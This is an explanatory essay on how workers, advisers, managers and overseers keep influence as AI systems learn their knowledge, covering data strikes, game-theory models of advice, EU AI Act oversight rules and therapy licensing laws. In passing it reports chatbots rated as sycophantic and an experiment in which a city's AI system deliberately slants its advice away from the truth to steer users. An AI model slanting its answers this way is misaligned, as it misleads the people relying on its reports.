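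Meta wanted ordinary knowledge, such as how to choose from a dropdown menu. Tens of thousands of employees could supply it, as could almost anyone else with a computer. An engineer who refused would have protected their own privacy but hardly affected what the AI learned. Meta would have had much more trouble replacing the only engineer who knew why an old system kept failing, and keystrokes might not have revealed the reason.

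### Where silence still works

People can most easily keep an advantage from what they know when few others know it and their work leaves few records. An ambassador who dines with a finance minister has this protection if he or she reports only part of the conversation. A mechanic who repairs machines by sound may have it too. Either can lose it if a colleague shares the information or a new device records it, such as a microphone installed in the factory.

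People who hide nothing still have some protection when the facts they know change quickly. Suppose half of what the two support workers know goes out of date between the periods, and they learn what replaces it. An AI trained on everything they revealed is then worth 40 rather than 80, and each worker earns 30 rather than 10. Hayek's shipper, who has news of a half-empty ship, benefits in the same way. But this protection lasts only while the new facts stay out of the records. A firm that stores every message can update its AI each night, so a sales representative who logs each client's latest plans is not protected.

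Secrecy can reduce people's influence as well as their pay. An official who never writes anything down has to persuade the minister in person, and a minister who can't see the official's reasoning may prefer an AI system that explains its own. The official keeps the most influence by sharing enough to show the minister that the rest of what they know is worth asking for.

### Withholding together

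When many people share the same knowledge, they have to withhold it together. In a data strike, people stop supplying the data that a company uses to build or run its AI systems. Carnegie Mellon University describes research recommending data strikes and data unions that would negotiate for their members. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes a similar case for people who produce information, and suggests tools for estimating what their data is worth so they know what to ask for. These proposals leave open how many people would have to join.

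Whether people can keep what they know from an AI system depends on how the AI learns. In Cullen and colleagues' model, an AI may gain equally from each person's records, gain less from each additional person's records, or simply copy the best worker. The table shows how much of the AI's ability a strike would remove if 100 equally skilled workers normally supplied the data. For diminishing gains, it uses the example of an AI whose ability is proportional to the square root of the number of contributors.

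| Workers on strike | Equal gain from each person | Diminishing gains | Copying the best worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 29% | 0% |
| 90 | 90% | 68% | 0% |
| 99 | 99% | 90% | 0% |

If the AI needs only one good example, a single worker who provides it can make it useless for the other 99 to hold back. The firm may also be willing to pay a worker to do so. In the earlier example, with both support workers holding back, either would reveal everything for a little over 15. The firm would save 40 on the two later wages, and the colleague who still held back would be left with 5.

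A data strike also comes too late for data the company already has. It would work best early on, or where old records go out of date quickly, and badly against a model that has already learned a skill that doesn't change. There is little evidence yet from actual data strikes. Meta's employees petitioned and complained, but they mostly could not stop supplying data without stopping work.

Actors have had more success by refusing to work. Ajunwa, a law professor, writes in the Yale Law Journal that the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from using AI to capture its members' work. The contract it won bars studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent. The actors were withholding labour as well as data, and studios couldn't finish films without them. Stars also have faces and voices that nobody else can supply. Background actors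 are easier to replace, and if each can consent separately, a studio only needs to find a few who will agree for little money.

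## How advisers change their advice when the listener can also ask an AI

People who can't keep their existing knowledge from an AI system still decide how hard to study the next question and what to tell the person who asked it. Both choices may change once that person can ask an AI the same question. A model from 1997 shows when an adviser stops learning, and one from 1982 shows how much of a biased adviser's account a listener can believe. Both predate today's chatbots, so applying them to AI is an inference that treats AI as one more way for a decision-maker to find things out. A third model, from September 2026, is about AI directly and describes how an adviser should slant a recommendation when the listener may also ask a chatbot.

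### Advisers who stop learning

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how a subordinate can control a decision that the boss has the formal right to make. The two must choose among several projects that look alike at first. At least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to pick blindly. Either can work to find out what the projects are worth. If the boss finds out, the boss picks their own favourite. Otherwise, the boss will approve an informed subordinate's proposal as long as the two have similar enough aims, because choosing alone would be riskier.

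Suppose a minister has to choose a new rail line and a transport official studies the possible routes. The official decides the matter only if the official knows the answer and the minister doesn't. If E is the chance that the minister is informed and e is the chance that the official is,

official's real authority = (1 − E) × e.

Studying routes takes effort, which is wasted if the minister already knows what to choose. Suppose the official's favourite route is worth 1 to the official and the effort costs e²/2. (Aghion and Tirole assume that the cost rises so steeply near certainty that nobody ever learns the answer for sure. The simpler cost used here drops that assumption to keep the sums easy.) The official then picks the e that makes

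(1 − E)e − e²/2

as large as possible, which is e = 1 − E. Real authority is therefore (1 − E)². If the minister's chance of being informed rises from 30% to 90%, the official's real authority falls from 0.49 to 0.01. An official who went on learning everything regardless would still have 0.1. The minister needs the advice less often, and the official, expecting this, has less advice to give.

The minister can lose too. Let the minister's favourite route be worth 1 to the minister and the official's favourite be worth a. The minister's payoff is

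E + (1 − E) × e × a = E + a(1 − E)².

The table uses a = 0.9, so the minister and the official mostly agree. In the last column, the minister instead gives the official the formal right to choose. That column assumes the minister's favourite route is worth 0.5 to the official.

| Chance that the minister is informed | Official's effort | Official's real authority | Minister's payoff | Minister's payoff if the official has the right to choose |
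|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A minister who knows nothing and relies on a diligent official gets a payoff of 0.90. If the minister has a 30% chance of knowing the answer, the payoff falls to 0.74, because the official studies less and sometimes neither of them knows the answer. The payoff returns to 0.90 only when the minister's chance of knowing reaches about 89%. So a moderately useful AI could leave a minister with good officials worse off, while an excellent one would leave the minister slightly better off despite the official's reduced effort. If a is 0.5 or less, the official's choices suit the minister badly, so the minister always gains from knowing more.

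Giving the official the right to choose the route restores much of the official's effort, because the minister can no longer overrule a route the official has found. This stops helping once the minister nearly always knows the answer.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss learns by looking into the question personally. They found that a boss with too little time to do this can be better off, because subordinates show more initiative. If AI gives ministers the time they lacked, it may remove that benefit. A minister might want to promise never to check an official's work with AI, but few officials would believe the promise when checking takes a minute.

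The result changes if officials also get AI. Suppose AI halves the effort needed to learn the answer. Under the simple effort formula used here, an official whose minister is informed 30% of the time would then learn the answer for certain, and the minister's payoff would rise to 0.93. Under Aghion and Tirole's steeper formula, the official would learn more than before but not be certain. Professional pride or pay for good advice, which the basic model leaves out, could also keep officials working.

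The model covers questions whose right answer nobody knows in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast these with monitoring, where everyone knows what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In monitoring, more checking makes people behave better. An AI system that catches contractors padding invoices should therefore improve their behavior, even if a similar system that second-guesses route planners makes them careless.

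Officials can also influence how much the minister learns, by sharing or withholding files that would make the minister's own search easier. In the model, officials share the files only if the fraction of their best payoff that they expect from the minister's choice is larger than e, their own chance of finding the answer. If e is 0.7, an official who expects 0.5 of that payoff withholds the files, and one who expects 0.8 shares them. An official with the formal right to choose has no such reason to hide anything, because the minister's knowledge can only help. By the same reasoning, officials who feel secure in their role should be more willing to open their files to a ministry's AI system.

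The minister doesn't always gain the influence an official loses. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems that propose the options, like the one that drew up the hospital shortlist, and argues that such a system can acquire real authority.

### Decision-makers who stop asking

An AI system can also lead decision-makers to do less research of their own. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) modelled a person who gets advice from an AI, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. They measured the quality of the final decision separately from the effort behind it, since a patient cares about getting the right treatment, not how long the doctor spent on the records.

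In the paper's main example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. Out of 100 patients, 10 are severely ill and would gain 3 points each from treatment, 30 have a mild condition and would gain 1 point each, and the other 60 would lose 3 points each. An AI system identifies the severely ill patients perfectly but can't distinguish between the other two groups.

| | Without AI | With AI |
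|---|---|---|
| Value of the decisions | 36.4 | 30.0 |
| Cost of the doctor's tests and reading | 24.4 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | 12.0 | 30.0 |

Without the AI, the doctor runs enough tests to find some of the mild cases as well as the severe ones. With it, the doctor treats the 10 severe cases and sends everyone else home, because testing the rest for mild cases is no longer worthwhile. The decisions are 17.6% worse, even though the AI makes no mistakes and the doctor responds sensibly. The doctor is better off because the doctor, not the patient, bears the cost of the tests.

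Chen and colleagues prove that AI advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when the truth has only two possibilities, such as whether or not a patient has a disease. This holds whatever choices are available, as long as the cost of gathering information follows a standard form. With three or more possibilities, AI advice can lower the average quality of decisions, and better AI doesn't always solve the problem. Where some AI advice does harm, there is a way of making the advice steadily more informative that first makes decisions worse and only later improves them.

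A minister often gathers more information by calling in officials. If the doctor's case carries over, a minister with a good AI briefing may stop calling them even when they know something that would improve the decision. The officials would then lose influence for a reason that has little to do with the value of what they know. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking how much follow-up testing and checking people do after they get AI advice. A ministry could count how often a briefing leads to a meeting with a specialist. The theory still needs testing on real ministers, who may be more willing to hold meetings than the model's doctor is to order tests.

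### Why listeners believe only part of what they hear

A minister who does call in an official has to decide how much of the advice to believe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk, in which an adviser can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. In the paper's model, the adviser knows a number the listener needs but wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat different. Crawford and Sobel found that the adviser can credibly report only which of several ranges the number falls in.

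Suppose the right budget for a programme could be anything from 0 to 100 million, and the official who runs it always wants 10 million more than the right amount. If the minister believed exact figures, an official who knew the right budget was 40 million would ask for 50, so the minister can't believe them. The minister can believe "less than 30 million" or "more than 30 million", however, and will respond with the middle of the range, 15 or 65 million. If the right budget is exactly 30 million, the official wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, and has no reason to prefer either statement. If the right budget is lower, the official prefers 15 to 65 and so tells the truth.

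Let μ be the gap between what the two people want, as a share of the whole range. If every budget in the range is equally likely and the harm from an error grows with its square, the official can credibly distinguish j ranges only if

μ < 1 / (2j(j − 1)).

The official can distinguish two ranges if μ is below 1/4, three if it is below 1/12 and four if it is below 1/24. In the example μ is 0.1, so the official can distinguish two ranges. That advice cuts the minister's typical error from about 29 million to about 18 million. An official who wanted 30 million extra couldn't say anything the minister would believe.

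### When a second source ends the conversation

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) extends this analysis to a listener who has another, imperfect source. That listener is in much the same position as a minister with a chatbot, though the paper isn't about AI. In one example, restated as a budget, the right amount is equally likely to be 0, 50 or 100 million, and the official wants about 33 million more than the right amount.

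When the minister has no other source, the official has no reason to lie about whether the right amount is 0. Denying it would make the minister spend 75 million, which is too much even for the official. If the minister also has a source that is right 70% of the time, the same lie would usually lead the minister to spend 50 million and sometimes 65 million, because the source brings the figure down. The official prefers either amount to nothing. The minister knows this and stops believing the official, and the average squared error rises by about 69%.

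The second source makes exaggeration safer for the official, because it limits how far the minister can be misled. Moreno de Barreda proves that, whatever the official's bias, a precise enough source ends useful communication. The minister loses nothing if the source is almost perfect, but is worse off if it is good enough to make the official exaggerate and not good enough to replace the official's advice. The minister would do better to promise not to use such a source, but would always have a reason to break that promise once the official has spoken.

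Moreno de Barreda also reviews models that reach the opposite conclusion. In one, the adviser cares about seeming honest, and the listener uses a second source to check what the adviser says. An official who expects to work with the same minister for years may be closer to that case, while a consultant on a single contract is probably closer to the example.

### Forecasts that make local advice less believable

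AI can also affect advice about matters on which it has no information. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) illustrates this with a company choosing the capacity of a new product line. Headquarters can commission a forecast of demand, but only the regional manager knows whether local suppliers and crews are ready. The manager wants a larger division, especially when demand is strong. A forecast of strong demand therefore gives the manager more reason to overstate how ready the suppliers and crews are, and gives headquarters less reason to believe the manager, even though the forecast contains no information about their readiness.

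In Jain and Roy's main example, the conflict of interest μ is about 0.025 if demand is weak and 0.26 if it is strong. Its expected value before the forecast is 0.08. The table shows how many distinctions the manager can credibly make about local conditions.

| What headquarters does | Distinctions the manager can make | Headquarters' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions no forecast | 3 | 0.0273 |
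| Publishes an exact forecast | 5 if demand is weak, none if it is strong | 0.0259 |
| Publishes a coarser forecast | 4 or 2, depending on the report | 0.0243 |
| Commissions no forecast but commits to a cap on capacity | The manager chooses freely up to the cap | 0.0067 |

A somewhat vague forecast works better here than an exact one because it keeps the manager's advice useful after both good and bad news. Headquarters can do better still by publishing only the vague version and keeping the detailed forecast for itself, since the manager's incentives depend on what is public. Headquarters must commit to the form of the published report before it sees the data.

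The gains from vagueness are fairly small. In Jain and Roy's calculations, a vague forecast was best in about four cases out of ten, and keeping both reports vague reduced headquarters' loss by at most about 10%. The cap cuts the loss by 72% compared with the best forecast, so a company that can commit to a cap has little need to fine-tune what it publishes.

Jain and Roy discuss companies and government budgets, not AI, but a cheap AI forecast of demand could have the same effect as the study they describe. The important difference is that headquarters can keep a consultant's report private, whereas the manager can ask the same chatbot the same question. Selective disclosure then works only if headquarters has data that the manager's AI system lacks.

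When an AI shares information can also affect how honestly people report what they know. Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, consider an AI assistant that knows a company's overall forecast and collects reports from two regional managers before they act. If the assistant shares the forecast first, a manager may overstate how strong a response they want so as to change what the other manager does. Sharing the forecast only after both managers have reported can keep their accounts of local facts honest in some cases where sharing it earlier would not. Sinchaisri and Wang note that a human go-between with the same information could do this too.

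A ministry could collect officials' reports before showing them the AI's forecast. But that wouldn't help in Moreno de Barreda's example, where the official exaggerates because the minister has another source, even though the official never sees the information from that source.

### Leaning against a predictable answer

An adviser can often predict what a popular chatbot will tell a listener by asking it the same question, whereas a second human's advice is harder to predict. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) examine how an adviser should respond. Their adviser has to make one recommendation without knowing whether the listener will also ask an AI. The adviser wants the listener's final judgement to match a target, which may be the truth or something that merely suits the adviser.

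The listener starts with a view of their own and combines it with whatever advice they get. Give the listener's own view a weight of 1, the adviser's recommendation a weight of A and the AI's answer a weight of P. If the listener asks the AI,

final judgement = (own view + A × recommendation + P × AI's answer) / (1 + A + P).

If the listener doesn't ask, the terms with P drop out. Let p be the chance that the listener asks, and let t = P/(1 + A), which measures trust in the AI relative to everything else the listener considers. The adviser's best recommendation is

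target + (target − own view)/A + Δ × (target − AI's answer),

where

Δ = (1 + 1/A) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p].

The first correction cancels the effect of the listener's starting view. The second offsets the AI's answer, so if that answer is below the target, the adviser gives one above the target by Δ.

Suppose an accountant wants a client to budget 100 for a building project. The client already expects 100, but the client's chatbot will say 80. The client gives equal weight to their own estimate, the chatbot's and the accountant's, so A and P are both 1 and t is 0.5. The table shows what the accountant should say.

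| Chance that the client asks the AI | Accountant's recommendation | Client's budget without the AI | Client's budget with the AI | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 50% | 106.2 | 103.1 | 95.4 | 15.4 |
| 60% | 108 | 104 | 96 | 16 |
| 90% | 116 | 108 | 98.7 | 8 |
| 100% | 120 | – | 100 | 0 |

An accountant who is sure the client will ask the chatbot can cancel out its answer by saying 120. The difficulty comes when the accountant doesn't know. If there is a 50% chance that the client will ask, saying 106.2 makes the client budget slightly too much without the chatbot and too little with it. This is still better than saying 100, which leaves an average squared error of 22.2. The error left by the best possible number is largest when the chance is 60%. Advisers may therefore have more trouble while only some clients use AI than once everyone does.

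The accountant should exaggerate most at intermediate levels of trust in the chatbot. If clients ignore the chatbot, the accountant has nothing to correct. If they trust it far more than the accountant, exaggerating hardly changes their minds when they consult it and misleads them when they don't. With a 50% chance of consultation, the recommendation peaks at about 108, when the client gives the chatbot nearly three times the accountant's weight, and falls back to about 103 at twenty times the weight. The accountant's expected error keeps growing with trust in the chatbot, even as the exaggeration shrinks.

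An adviser does worse when the chatbot's answers are less predictable. If the answers average 80 but typically vary by about 10 either way, the accountant's average squared error rises from 15.4 to 20.9 when there is a 50% chance that the client consults the chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri also consider people who believe their AI knows private things about them that the adviser doesn't. These people give the AI more weight relative to the adviser, so the adviser has less control over their final decision.

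### Sixty-nine students as city managers

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online game in which 69 participants played city managers as part of a university course assignment. In each round they made a forecast, such as how many applications a grant programme would get, then saw advice and made a final forecast. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and presented it as coming from a personal AI, a human expert or the city's own AI system, which played the part of the adviser.

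When participants saw both AI recommendations, their final forecasts were weighted about 35% to their own first guess, 37% to the city's system and 28% to the personal AI. This puts t at about 0.39, fairly close to the 0.5 in the accountant's example.

In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see what the personal AI recommended. With a four-character code, they got the advice about half the time. With ten characters and eight seconds, they got it 20% of the time, although they tried the code in 42% of their attempts to play these rounds. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people never got the advice, 29 got it both times and 12 got it once. An adviser who knows a client well may therefore be much less uncertain about whether that client will see the AI's advice than the averages suggest.

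In the last part of the game, the city's system slanted its advice to offset the personal AI's error. If the personal AI was 50 too low, the city's system was set 50 too high. Participants' average error was 24.9 with slanted advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice. The 95% interval for the difference of 5.5 runs from 15.4 in favour of slanting to 4.5 against it, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Averaging the two recommendations would have given exactly the right answer, but participants also gave weight to their first guesses.

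This test was easier for the adviser than real life would be. The researchers knew the true answer when they set the slanted advice, and they used a simple rule instead of the model's best recommendation. The game also set one AI system against another, so it doesn't show how people would combine a chatbot's answer with advice from an official they know.

An adviser also can't work out t by asking people how much they trust AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody before deciding. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but donations didn't differ between the groups. People may say they trust an adviser more without acting any differently.

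### Listeners who see through slanted advice

The client in Liu and Sinchaisri's model believes the accountant's figure. Participants in their game had little chance to do otherwise, because nobody told them that some of the advice was slanted. But a client who knows that accountants add about 6 when the chatbot's figure is 80 can subtract 6. The accountant would then have to add more, and the client would subtract more. The listener in Sobel and Crawford's model expects this from the start and treats the advice as only a rough range. Real clients probably fall between the two, and may become more suspicious as they learn that advisers check the chatbot first.

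Clients can also ask an accountant for the invoices and calculations behind the advice and have the chatbot check them. In cheap talk models, the listener can't verify anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate family of models in which information is verifiable, so advisers can withhold it but can't lie about it. If AI makes more documents easy to check, more advice should fit those models. Advisers would then find it harder to inflate a figure and would gain more from choosing which documents to show.

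An accountant who says a job will cost 116 when it ends up costing 100 also has to explain the difference afterwards. Liu and Sinchaisri allow for a penalty for departing from a standard recommendation, which makes the adviser slant less. They also consider an adviser who gives the honest figure and spends money or effort on being trusted more, for example by getting a certificate or explaining the advice better. For the accountant, with a 50% chance that the client asks the chatbot, slanting reduces the average squared error from 22.2 to 15.4. If a certificate tripled the weight the client gave the accountant, an honest recommendation of 100 would reduce the error to 8.

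## Blocking AI adoption and requiring by law that people be consulted

An accountant who competes with a client's chatbot has to give advice worth hearing, but other people can keep their influence without knowing more than the AI does. Some decide whether their organisation uses an AI system, and others have a legal right to take part in a decision. A better AI doesn't directly remove either advantage, but it increases what everyone else loses by letting these people keep it.

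### Approving a system that shrinks your job

Executives can buy an AI system, but they depend on middle managers to put it to use. A manager who dislikes the system can order another trial, confine it to a trivial task or report that it doesn't suit the team. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) cites an older example from football factories in Pakistan, where workers misled the owners about a cost-saving technology and few factories adopted it, although it would clearly have been profitable. Those workers relied on knowing something the owners didn't, but a manager whose approval the firm needs can refuse a system without that advantage.

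Managers have the most reason to refuse what Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang call "self-disruptive technologies", which improve an organisation's performance while eroding the authority, discretion or legitimacy of the role responsible for approving them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma* summarises their argument, which describes three ways the approver can lose.

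An AI system can save a firm a lot of money and still leave the manager who has to approve it worse off. If a procurement manager approves a system that chooses suppliers, the manager's work shrinks from making choices to watching the system make them, which Narayandas and Zhang call role compression. An analytics team at headquarters may now set the criteria, which they call a control shift. The manager may also end up with fewer staff and a smaller budget, which they call span erosion.

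Suppose an AI system would save a firm 500,000 a year and raise the manager's bonus by 5,000, but cost the manager a promotion worth 20,000, so the manager would rather refuse it. The firm could win approval by making up the 15,000 difference, and the manager could hold out for more, up to what it would cost the firm to overrule the manager. Narayandas and Zhang propose compensating the manager mostly with status and security. They suggest offering a new role built around harder judgements, the right to override the system, a credible promise of another post, and public backing from a senior executive, as well as presenting the system as an aid. They think these measures work only as a package, because a manager who can override the AI but has nothing else to do will still feel useless.

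This framework predicts resistance but does not measure it. A manager with the right to override recommendations may overrule good ones to look useful, which would lose the firm part of the saving it paid for.

### Two thousand managers and three videos

Merritt and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment on how managers respond to news about AI. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee, and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos lasting about two minutes. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers. The third, for the control group, gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about what they intended to do.

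The table gives the results compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

| What managers said they would do | After the video on lost jobs | After the video on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt or expand AI in their own team | −0.40 | No clear effect |
| Argue for more AI in the organisation | −0.44 | No clear effect |
| Increase staff over the next year | −0.2 | No clear effect |
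| Argue for hiring and against layoffs | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These are large effects for a short video. About two in three managers who saw the video on lost jobs were less keen on AI than the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. Good news about productivity had little effect, probably because most managers had already heard it. It mainly affected managers whose teams rarely used AI, who became about 0.2 standard deviations more willing to argue for AI.

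The experiment supports part of the gatekeeping claim. What managers hear about AI clearly affects their plans for it, and a firm whose managers have just read about mass redundancies may move slowly on its AI plans. But Merritt and colleagues measured intentions minutes after participants watched a video, and they list real decisions about AI as a subject for later research.

The experiment also doesn't show that managers were protecting themselves. The video was about workers in general, and about 70% of the fall in adoption plans was associated with changes in how useful and how risky managers thought AI was. Managers would give the same answers if they had concluded that AI was a worse idea than it seemed, or if they felt less certain about the future and wanted to put off every big decision. That uncertainty would also explain why hiring plans fell. Managers who had been planning to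 hire cut their AI plans the most.

Some of the background answers suggest that managers were not acting to protect themselves. Before the videos, over 70% of managers felt positive about AI, and fewer than 3% expected their teams to use less of it. In the control group, managers with more authority over decisions were more positive about AI, although they were best placed to block it. That is only a correlation, and managers may not admit in a survey that they are protecting their own position. A more direct experiment would show some managers evidence that AI replaces managers and others evidence that it replaces their staff, then check a year later which systems their teams were using.

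Surveys about employees' "sabotage" of AI are even weaker evidence, and can have the same faults as software companies' surveys of hoarding. If a survey counts refusing to use a tool as sabotage, its total will include people who find the tool unreliable or haven't yet done the training, as well as anyone who feeds it false data.

Chatbots are also harder to block than machines. A factory owner can't install new equipment without the workers noticing, but staff can open a free chatbot in a browser whatever their manager thinks, as the intelligence analyst who misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo apparently did. A manager who refuses to buy the official system can still find that the team and senior executives have stopped asking for the manager's opinion.

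### The European right to oversee

A legal right is harder to get round, and the European Union's AI Act creates one for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical trait, at least two qualified people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt.

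Organisations that use a high-risk system have a duty too. *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". As written, this comes close to guaranteeing real authority, since the person must both understand the decision and have the power to change it.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit, policing, migration and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.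 The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

The amendment also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of these systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That criticism is fairly good news for information holders who hope to keep a role, because the amendment kept their right and changed only when it takes effect.

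But the Act requires human oversight without protecting the jobs of the people an AI system replaces. A bank can replace forty credit analysts and train three people to oversee the system. The high-risk list also leaves out general policy advice, so a minister can replace an economist with a chatbot without appointing anyone to oversee it.

### Work that needs a licence

Licensing rules can reserve work for a named occupation. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has allowed only licensed professionals to offer therapy since August 2025. Therapists may use AI for appointments, billing and records, and may let it draft a treatment plan if they review and approve it. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

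*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to the list as of November 2026. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* shows that "ban" is a loose description. Tennessee only stops companies from presenting an AI as a therapist. Colorado does the same and will stop health plans from paying for AI therapy, but it doesn't forbid companies from offering the chatbots. Utah expressly allows mental health chatbots that disclose what they are.

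California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have stopped companies from offering therapy through chatbots and made clinicians approve much of what AI tools did. Supporters said this would keep clinicians involved in care, while opponents said it would overload them with routine approvals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad on 30 September 2026. He invited a narrower version, and the bill's author plans to try again in the session that opens on 7 December.

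The veto burdens the people who hold it, because they have to check every output before approving it. A therapist who spends the afternoon confirming routine screening results has less time for clients.

### Union contracts and duties to consult

Unions can win similar rights by contract, as American actors did over AI avatars after their 2023 strike. A contract could also set a minimum number of staff or require the union's agreement before a firm automates a task. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes a provision that allows collective agreements more favourable to workers than the Act itself.

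A clause in a union contract binds only the employers who signed it, and only until the contract expires, when the union has to win it again. If AI can do most of the members' work by then, a strike will threaten the employer much less, so the union will struggle to renew the clause just when its members most need it. A licensing law doesn't expire this way, and changing it requires persuading a legislature.

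A legal duty to consult people gives them less influence than the power to block AI adoption. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This gives them time to object, but the Act gives them no veto, and any stronger right has to come from national law or a contract. Similarly, American agencies can adopt a rule despite thousands of public objections.

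A duty to consult gives people a chance to present facts to a decision-maker who would not otherwise have asked for them. A nurse who knows that a planned rota system ignores travel time between clinics can say so before the system starts. The employer has more reason to listen if a court could overturn the decision. The nurse's influence still depends on knowing something useful.

### Managers who check the machine's work

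A required signature brings real authority only if the person signing reads the work and notices when it's wrong.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested how well managers do this. They gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to check up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. All the managers in a field got the same documents. A random third read that the drafts came from an AI tool, a third that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex.

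The score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's corrections that were right:

score = 2 × errors caught / (items flagged + errors present).

If the documents contain 10 errors and a manager flags 8 items, 4 of them correctly, the score is 8/18, or 0.44.

Among all 813 managers in the analysis, describing the AI as an employee rather than a tool made no clear difference to any of the main results. The effect that attracted attention appeared only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, a group that made up 23% of the 1,261 people in an earlier survey. In that group, managers who thought they were checking an AI employee's work scored about 0.07 lower than those checking an AI tool's work, who scored 0.44, a difference of 16%. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and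 8 points more to the AI. Requests for someone else to review the documents rose from 50% to about 72%, although an unnecessary request cost the manager money.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a short summary of the research, gives the fall as 18% but doesn't mention that it occurred only in this group. If the group made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it contained only about 190 people, a little over 60 for each description. The research paper is also a draft marked preliminary. In the finding's favour, Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by firm size, industry or their own use of AI, and managers didn't treat the human employee's work as carelessly.

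Blame could explain the effect. Managers expect to answer for what they produce with a tool such as a spreadsheet, but they expect an employee they supervise to answer for some of the work, and nobody can discipline ALEX-3. The managers who asked for a second review were passing the work to another person, who might also pass it on.

The EU's AI Act tells developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The employer's organisation chart is part of that context, and it is drawn up long after the developer has written the warnings.

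The less publicised result, which may matter more, is that managers who thought they were checking an ordinary AI tool's work averaged only 0.48 out of 1. They missed or misjudged a great deal, even though they were experienced and were reviewing the kind of document they handle at work. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter's complaint that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea".

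### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

A required reviewer can also have too much real authority. In this invented example, an AI system sorts 1,000 job applications, and a reviewer notices 40% of its mistakes but reverses 5% of its correct decisions. The table shows what happens as the AI improves and the reviewer's two rates stay the same.

| Mistakes by the AI | Mistakes the reviewer corrects | Good decisions the reviewer spoils | Mistakes in the end |
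|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

The review helps applicants while the AI is wrong more than about 11% of the time, and hurts them below that rate. In the last row, the reviewer changes 57 decisions. That is a good deal of influence, but it triples the number of mistakes. Signing off on all the AI's decisions unread would do less harm, but the reviewer would then have no influence.

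A high rate of overruling the AI is therefore no more reassuring than a low one. The public benefits only if reviewers are good at picking which decisions to overrule. If this reviewer wrongly overruled only 0.5% of the good decisions, the review would help in every row of the table. Reviewers are more likely to manage that if they overrule the system only when they have information it lacks, for instance from interviewing the applicant.

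### Protecting an occupation or protecting the public

Supporters usually describe these rules as protection for patients, applicants or citizens, while critics see them as a way for an occupation to keep out cheaper competitors. The Illinois law's stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. But *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (National Law Review, 2025) adds the aim of "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers".

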